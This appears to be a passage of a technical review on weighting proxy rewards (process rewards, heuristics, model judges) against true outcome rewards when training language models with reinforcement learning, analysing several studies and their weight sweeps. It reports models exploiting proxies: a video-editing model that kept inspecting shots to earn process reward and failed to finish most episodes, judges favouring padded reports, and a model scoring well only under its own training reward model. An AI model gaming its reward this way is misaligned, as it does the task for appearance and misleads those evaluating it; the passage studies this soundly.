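This form of the bound requires the learner to average the losses from each source before weighting them. If the learner summed the losses over individual examples instead, the feedback would eventually outweigh the translations at any positive weight as more feedback came in.

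Because nobody knows Δ or α in advance, the algorithm trains a policy at each of several weights and keeps the one that does best on professional translations not used for training. This selection has its own error, which falls only as the number of professional translations rises, so a very small set may not identify a good weight.

Zhang and colleagues also show that treating proxy data as true data can greatly slow learning. In their example, two actions have true costs of 0.5 and 0.5 − Δ/2, but the proxy data put the second at 0.5 + Δ/2. After enough proxy data, a standard method that tries uncertain actions has too little uncertainty about the second action to try it. The method then needs a number of rounds exponential in 1/Δ to find that this action is better.

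The experiments used 524 classification datasets and reversed the roles: the feedback was correct, and the initial expert labels could be biased. Choosing from eight weights worked better overall than choosing only between the two sources or weighting their examples equally. When every expert label was wrong, learners that ignored those labels did best, and the adaptive method did slightly worse because it had to learn to ignore them.

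Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use a proxy to shorten the learner's planning horizon. Their proxy is a heuristic h(s), a guess at the best return available from state s. If w is the weight on the heuristic, the learner maximizes the reward

r + wγE[h(s′)]

with a discount factor of (1−w)γ instead of γ. The heuristic takes over part of the job of judging long-term consequences. With γ = 0.99, the learner's effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is 100 steps. A weight of 0.05 reduces it to about 17 steps, and a weight of 1 leaves the learner to consider only the immediate reward and the heuristic's value for the next state.

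Shorter horizons require less data, but they make the learner rely more on the heuristic h. If h is exactly right, the best policy is the same at every weight. Adding a constant to h also leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends, because every step's reward rises by the same amount. The heuristic's usefulness depends on whether it orders the states correctly.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate this in a row of ten states. At w = 0.5, estimating h from a policy that moved at random led to the optimal policy, because the random policy's values followed the same trend as the correct ones. Estimating h from a short-sighted policy did not, although that policy earned more from the starting state. Their algorithm therefore lowers the weight as the learner collects data, so that the learner eventually maximizes the original reward.

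Ordinary potential-based shaping keeps the original discount factor. Cheng and colleagues point out that it may not speed up learning, because the algorithm still estimates long-term consequences itself.

A proxy can also guide exploration without remaining in the final objective. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* analyzes an algorithm that uses rough estimates of each state's value to give larger exploration bonuses to more promising states and to limit how optimistic the learner can be about the others. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, good estimates can let the agent ignore the half that doesn't contain the goal. The bonuses shrink as the agent revisits a state, so they don't permanently bias the final policy, as a fixed proxy weight could. The guarantee requires that the estimates, multiplied by some constant, are never below the best achievable values.

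### Correcting the proxy instead of blending it

A designer can use the judge to reduce noise without accepting its bias. To do this, the designer averages the judge's scores over all reports, then adds the average of R − P over the reports the expert graded. If the graded reports are a random sample, the judge's bias cancels on average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference when the proxy is a model's prediction. It is closely related to control variates, quantities with a known average that are used to reduce the noise in an estimate.

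The designer can also multiply the judge's scores by a coefficient c and correct them with R − cP. If the judge has scored a very large number of reports, the best coefficient is Cov(R, P)/Var(P). The variance is then

(1−ρ²)Var(R)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the expert's grades on individual reports. At ρ = 0.9, this makes 100 grades as informative as about 526. At ρ = 0.3, they are worth only about 110.

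The next table compares this method with the best blend in the estimation example. The squared errors are again in ten-thousandths.

| Grades | Grades alone | Best blend | Corrected judge, ρ = 0.9 | Corrected judge, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 50 | 19 | 91 |
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 4.8 | 23 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

With an accurate judge, the corrected estimate is better throughout. With a weakly correlated judge and few grades, the blend is better, because the judge's average score can be nearly right even when its individual scores are not. However, the designer must know the judge's bias to find the best blend, but can estimate the best coefficient for the corrected estimate from the grades.

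For training, the designer can give each report the reward

P + (z/q)(R − P),

where q is the share of reports that the expert grades at random, and z is 1 for a graded report and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge gives a padded report 0.95, the expert would give it 0.60, and q is 0.01. The reward is 0.95 if the report is ungraded and 0.95 − 35 = −34.05 if it is graded, which averages 0.60.

Such extreme rewards make updates noisy, but ignoring the judge and dividing the expert's grades by the grading rate can make them noisier. Missing grades add variance proportional to the average of (R − P)² with the correction and to the average of R² without the judge. If the judge's typical error is 0.2 and half of all reports pass, the correction adds 8% as much variance as ignoring the judge does.

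Majumdar, Doshi-Velez and Parbhoo, in *Reward-Shaping Control Variates for Off-Policy Evaluation Under Sparse Rewards*, presented a related estimator at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It uses episodes from one policy to estimate the return of another:

1. Weight each recorded reward by how much more likely the new policy was to take the actions leading to it. Adding these up gives a noisy estimate Y for each episode.
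2. Learn a potential Φ for each state, and compute the shaping terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with the same weights.
3. Subtract the average of each shaping term, so that adding any multiple of it leaves the expected estimate unchanged.
4. Choose the multiples that cancel as much of the noise in Y as possible.

With a single shaping term C, the best multiple is −Cov(C, Y)/Var(C), which reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between C and Y. The method fits Φ on some episodes and evaluates the policy on others. Majumdar and colleagues report lower variance and lower squared error than standard estimators at several levels of sparsity. The multiples affect only noise, so a large one doesn't bias the estimate toward a worse policy. But the work concerns evaluation and doesn't show that the estimator improves training.

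Correction can fail for several reasons. If the expert grades only reports that users complain about, the differences are not representative and the bias remains. Bias can also remain if the grades predate a policy change, because the judge's errors may be different on the new reports. With c fixed at 1, a noisy judge can increase the variance when Var(P) is more than twice Cov(R, P). If the expert grades only a few reports, they may not include a rare but serious error, such as fabricated sources in 1% of reports.

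Even a perfect correction doesn't solve the problem of rare success. The expected corrected reward is R, so when all of the assistant's reports fail, the correction cancels, on average, the judge's preferences among them, which the learner needed to get started. Majumdar and colleagues' estimator has the same limitation. If no recorded episode succeeds, Y is zero in every episode and the shaping terms have no noise to cancel.

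## What have experiments with fixed weights found?

In three experiments, the proxy was a process reward from a language model and the true reward was an outcome reward. Two were sweeps of fixed weights on language models, and both got their best results with a moderate weight on the process reward. In the third, a fixed weight of 0.5 did worse overall than no process reward. The researchers mostly trained one model per weight, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact location of the best weight.

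### A fixed weight against a decaying one

The clearest harm from a fixed weight appears in the video-editing experiment in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that can also process images, to edit movie trailers. They used 716 tasks from 43 films for training and 81 tasks from six other films for testing. The tasks are of four types: choosing shots, ordering them, deciding where each one starts and stops (the rough cut), and adding dialogue, music and transitions (the fine cut). The model can take up to 100 turns per episode and can make several calls per turn to tools such as an image viewer.

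The outcome reward is a score from 0 to 1 for the finished edit. A program scores the choice and order of shots by comparing the edit with the released trailer. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplies part of the score for rough cuts and all of it for fine cuts. The process reward comes from a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rates each turn −1, 0 or +1 three times, and the researchers average the three ratings.

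The experiment compared outcome-only training with two ways of adding the process reward, for 50 updates each. One run kept λ at 0.5 throughout. The other kept it at 0.5 until update 20 and then lowered it to zero by update 30. The decay was steep at first, so λ had already fallen to 0.06 by update 25.

| Test result | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed λ = 0.5 | Decayed λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
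| Ordering shots | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Truncated episodes | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Average turns | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |

The fixed-weight model hit a limit on turns or text before finishing in 44.1% of test episodes. A missing or malformed answer file scores zero. At choosing shots, the fixed-weight model did worse than the untrained one and about as well as submitting every candidate shot, which would score 0.478.

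The judge's rules may explain why the model kept going. A turn earns +1 if it brings new relevant information, makes a verified correction or clearly advances the edit. Routine file operations earn 0, as does a valid answer file by itself. Looking at one more shot can therefore earn more than finishing. The training method also credits each process score only to the turn that earned it, so if extra inspection at turn 40 makes the model run out of turns at 100, only the outcome reward penalizes that inspection.

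Training with the fixed weight still beat outcome-only training on the fine cut, by 0.239 to 0.201. This is the longest task, and the untrained model already took 87 turns on it. After training with the fixed weight, the model took 85. On the other three types, the average rose from 15–22 turns to 70–85. So the process reward had less room to lengthen fine-cut episodes.

It may also have been more informative there. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 36% of the untrained model's fine-cut turns as negative, but at most about 12% on the other types. Outcome-only training gives every turn in an episode the same credit, which hurts more when an episode mixes good and bad turns.

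The researchers trained each variant once, using the same random seed for all of them, and tested each model four times on every task. The repeated tests measure variation in the model's sampling but not variation between training runs. With one run per variant and only 26 tasks, the fine-cut advantage of 0.038 is weak evidence.

The comparison between fixed and decayed weights is stronger because the decayed run continued from the fixed run's checkpoint at update 20. The gap also appeared on the training tasks, where the average outcome reward over the last ten updates was 0.257 with the fixed weight, 0.394 with the decayed weight and 0.356 with the outcome alone. However, the researchers chose the decay period after looking at the fixed run's training curves. They also tried only one positive fixed weight, and a smaller one might have helped without causing so many truncated episodes.

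Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, studied exploration bonuses for game-playing agents. These bonuses often help greatly in games where reward is hard to find. In easier games, an agent with a bonus can keep exploring when it could be scoring, and it then does worse than an agent that learns from the game's score alone. Chen and colleagues adjust the weight on the bonus automatically during training and report consistent gains across 61 Atari games.

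Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the weight depend on the state and action. Their method learns the weights that lead to the most true reward. On a pole-balancing task and simulated robots, it made full use of helpful shaping rewards and learned to ignore unhelpful ones, while a single fixed weight cannot do both.

### A sweep on mathematics and tool use

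Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *SCRIBE*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 10,000 mathematics and tool-use problems. A small model divides each solution into subgoals and matches each subgoal to a checklist for that kind of reasoning. GPT-5-mini scores each subgoal from 0 to 3 against its checklist. For example, a solution loses a point if it establishes c < 44.75 for a whole number c but never concludes that c is at most 44. Each score is calibrated against how often it goes with a correct final answer, and the process reward is a weighted average of the calibrated scores.

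The experiments used four values of the proxy weight w. MATH500 contains 500 mathematics problems, AIME25 contains 30 harder problems from a high-school contest, and BFCL measures how well a model calls tools.

| w | λ | MATH500 | AIME25 | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 89.1 | 43.3 | 33.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 92.1 | 51.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 95.8 | 63.3 | 51.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 91.0 | 51.7 | 36.1 |
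| 0.7 | 2.33 | 82.7 | 33.4 | 29.9 |

At w = 0.7, the model did worse than before training on all three benchmarks. The weighted sum itself may be the cause. If both rewards run from 0 to 1, a wrong solution gets a higher total reward than a right one when its process score is higher by more than (1−w)/w, which is 0.43 at this weight. A neat but wrong solution could easily score that much higher.

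The drop between 0.3 and 0.5 is harder to explain this way. At w = 0.5, a wrong solution can score no higher than a right one, although the blended reward could still favor a tidy method that succeeds less often. In standard GRPO, the weight also has no effect when all attempts at a problem are right or all are wrong. Yet the BFCL score rises by 18 points between 0.1 and 0.3 and falls by 15 between 0.3 and 0.5.

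A peak this sharp needs repeated training runs to confirm it. Jiang and Ferraro say they average results over eight independent runs, but they don't say whether these are eight training runs or eight tests of one model, and they report no measure of spread for the sweep. On AIME25, a weight of 0.3 beats the neighboring weights by three or four problems.

The sweep has no run at w = 0, so we can't tell from it how much the process reward adds to outcome-only training. A simpler process reward without the checklists scored 44.6 on BFCL, higher than SCRIBE at every weight except 0.3. If the sweep is reliable, choosing a good weight matters at least as much on this benchmark as designing a good process reward.

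### A sweep on persuasion

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained Qwen3-4B to persuade a person simulated by a larger model, Qwen3-14B, which follows a hidden psychological profile. The outcome reward is the sum of two scores. The first is +3 if the simulated person fully accepts the proposal, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. The second is a judge's score between −2 and +2 for the persuader's strategy.

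For the process reward, the researchers ask the simulated person three yes-or-no questions after each turn, such as whether the persuader understands the person's worries. They ask these in a copy of the conversation, which they then discard. The probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the questions, gives a belief score from −1 to 1. Each turn earns half the change in this score, so the rewards add up to half the difference between the final and initial scores, however long the conversation is.

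The researchers trained one model at each of three weights and tested them on 120 new scenarios. The table lists all seven checkpoints they tested. The average goal reward, which leaves out the judge's strategy score, is calculated from the published shares of each outcome.

| λ | Training step | Full acceptance | Average final belief | Average goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 21.7% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
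| 0 | 80 | 35.8% | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 52.5% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 50.8% | 0.56 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 50 | 30.0% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 60 | 25.0% | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 80 | 17.5% | 0.58 | 0.37 |

The best checkpoint at λ = 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 61%, compared with 28% to 45% at λ = 0 and 22% to 39% at λ = 1. These intervals account for the limited number of test scenarios but not for variation between training runs. The model at λ = 0 may also have needed more training. Its acceptance rate rose by 14 points between steps 60 and 80, but the researchers tested no checkpoint after step 80, although training continued to at least step 180.

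Part of the benefit of λ = 0.5 fits the usual explanation for why a proxy speeds up learning, which is that it provides a gradient when the true reward doesn't. With four conversations per scenario, 21.0% of groups at λ = 0 had identical outcome rewards and so gave no gradient. This share reached about 35% by step 180. At λ = 0.5, 10.3% of groups had identical outcome rewards, and the process rewards still differed in 83% of those.

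Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result at λ = 1 to the process reward, which hardly distinguishes full from conditional acceptance. At λ = 0.5, its weighted total averaged 0.479 for conversations that ended in full acceptance and 0.461 for conditional acceptance. The two rewards are also associated with different behavior. Of 13 conversational moves, spelling out who will do what, and when, had the least favorable association with the process reward, but it was associated with a 16-point higher chance of acceptance. Open questions about the person's concerns had the most favorable association with the process reward and no significant association with acceptance.

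Yet λ = 1 looked best in the training conversations, where its acceptance rate peaked at 58.3%, compared with 52.1% at λ = 0.5. Between steps 60 and 80, its acceptance rate rose in training but fell from 25.0% to 17.5% on the test scenarios. The test allows ten turns instead of six, which helped the models at the other two weights. So at least part of the failure at λ = 1 was a failure to generalize to new scenarios and longer conversations. Theories about which policy is optimal for a weighted sum do not cover such failures.

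### Using the process reward only under a condition

A designer can use the process reward only where the outcome reward provides no training signal, instead of adding it everywhere. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does this for mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer. It uses only the outcome reward when a group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, only the process reward when every attempt fails, and neither when every attempt succeeds.

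Groups in which every attempt fails are common. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct made no correct attempt on 45.6% of problems in the MATH dataset, and one pass of outcome-only training through the data reduced that share only to 39.9%. The next table shows this model's results on two of the six test sets and its average over all six.

| Training reward | AMC | MATH-500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
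| Outcome only, standard GRPO | 15.1 | 39.8 | 24.8 |
| Outcome only, Dr. GRPO | 15.7 | 44.4 | 26.6 |
| Process only, one score per solution | 3.6 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Process only, credit for each step | 7.2 | 34.0 | 21.7 |
| Conditional, one score per solution | 25.3 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| Conditional, credit for each step (VeriGate) | 27.7 | 41.6 | 27.8 |

The condition protects against a bad process reward. With one score per solution, it raises the average from 10.0 to 26.7. The benefit over outcome-only training is much smaller. VeriGate beats standard GRPO by 3.0 points, mostly because of AMC, and beats Dr. GRPO, an outcome-only variant of GRPO, by 1.2.

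Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures average the percentage gains on each test set, so a small change from a low score has a large effect on the average. Most of the 12% comes from AIME-24, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10.00%, which is one more correct answer out of 30.

A model trained on the process reward alone can score much higher with the reward model used in training than with another one. In a separate test on hard problems, the model trained on one process score per solution scored 0.51 with the training reward model but only 0.03 with another. VeriGate's model scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both models got fewer than 2% of the final answers right.

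Agrawal and colleagues also tested a mixture of the two rewards on every problem. They prefer VeriGate's condition because a mixture adds a weight to tune and uses the process reward even where the outcome reward is informative. But because the weight cancels in standard GRPO when every attempt fails, a tiny fixed weight would have much the same effect as the condition in any group with a failure. The main difference is when every attempt succeeds. The process reward alone would then determine the advantages under a tiny weight, while VeriGate ignores it.

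In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a solution's reasoning only if its final answer was right. They trained a small model, with 107 million parameters, on four kinds of artificial logic puzzle. The model had to work out what follows from a series of events (deduction), find a missing event (abduction), infer a general rule (induction), or apply a relation to a new case (analogy). A program scored the final answer (A) and the complete reasoning (P) as 0 or 1 each. The reward was 0.8P + 0.2A if the answer was right, and zero otherwise.

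This rule is equivalent to an ordinary fixed blend. In their tests, a solution counts only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. If S is 1 for such a solution and 0 for any other, the training reward is exactly

0.8S + 0.2A.

S is the true reward here, and the final answer is the proxy, with w = 0.2. The proxy errs only by rewarding right answers reached by wrong reasoning, so the error is always 0 or 1. By the error bound, the blend-optimal policy loses at most 0.2 of the best achievable success rate. An unconditional sum would also give 0.8 for correct reasoning with a wrong answer. The large coefficient on P is much safer here than in SCRIBE, because a program verifies the reasoning instead of a model judging it.

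Zhu and colleagues kept the reward unchanged and varied the difficulty of the training puzzles in 15 ways. They measured the share of puzzles that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. At difficulty levels outside the training data, this share rose on average for deduction, induction and analogy but fell for abduction. The same reward can therefore have different results depending on the training data, which a weight sweep usually holds fixed.

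### Why the bounds do not apply literally

The loss bound assumes that the learner maximizes one fixed sum of returns. This assumption did not hold for the video-editing model or the two sweeps, because they used GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group of attempts.

In the persuasion study, the outcome reward is divided by its standard deviation σ within the group, but the process reward is not. If we ignore how the method distributes the process reward over turns, each conversation receives the signal

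(R − R̄)/σ + λ(P − P̄) = [(R − R̄) + λσ(P − P̄)]/σ,

where R̄ and P̄ are the group averages. The multiplier on the original scale is therefore λσ, which differs between groups. For example, three acceptances and one rejection have a standard deviation of 3, so λ = 0.5 acts like 1.5. Two full and two conditional acceptances have a standard deviation of 1.15, so λ = 0.5 acts like 0.58. On average, Liu and colleagues find, this rescaling amplifies λ about threefold.

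The video-editing experiment departs further from a fixed sum. The researchers normalize process scores separately at each turn, across the attempts at the same task that reach that turn, so if every attempt's score at turn 30 rises by the same amount, the training signal doesn't change. The model learns to do better at turn 30 than its other attempts did, rather than to maximize its total process reward.

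Both sweeps also use a KL penalty, so an intermediate weight could perform best even if every run reached its optimum.

Some models can be compared without choosing a value for λ. At step 60, the persuasion model at λ = 1 had both a lower average goal reward than the model at λ = 0.5 (0.38 against 1.33) and a lower final belief (0.58 against 0.67), so it would score worse under any fixed positive weights on these two averages. This suggests that the weighted sum alone didn't cause the poor result and that learning or generalization also failed. It isn't proof, because the effective weight varies between scenarios and the averages leave out the strategy score and the KL penalty.

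### Tuning weights by trial and error

A middle weight in a sweep can also score best by chance. If the weight had no effect and a researcher trained one model at each of four weights, one of the two middle weights would still score highest half the time. With three weights, the middle one would score highest a third of the time. In SCRIBE, 0.3 was the best weight on all three benchmarks, but these results are not independent confirmations because all three scores at a given weight come from the same training setup.

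If training runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring of four equally good weights will, on average, score about 3 points above its true performance. Jiang and Ferraro swept the weight on the same benchmarks as their main results, and their headline score of 63.3 on AIME25 is the highest in the sweep. Liu and colleagues compared both weights and checkpoints on their 120 test scenarios. They warn against choosing λ by training reward, which would have led them to λ = 1, but they had no unused scenarios left to confirm their choice of 0.5.

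Designers often adjust a dense reward by hand until training goes well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used computational experiments to show that a reward tuned this way can be overfitted to a particular learning algorithm and its settings, so that a different reward would be better for another algorithm. They then watched experts design rewards and found signs of the same problem. The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in isolation, although a learner maximizes total reward over an episode.

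The best weight in the persuasion study could depend on its training settings. With sixteen conversations per scenario instead of four, fewer groups would have identical outcomes, so training would depend less on the process reward.
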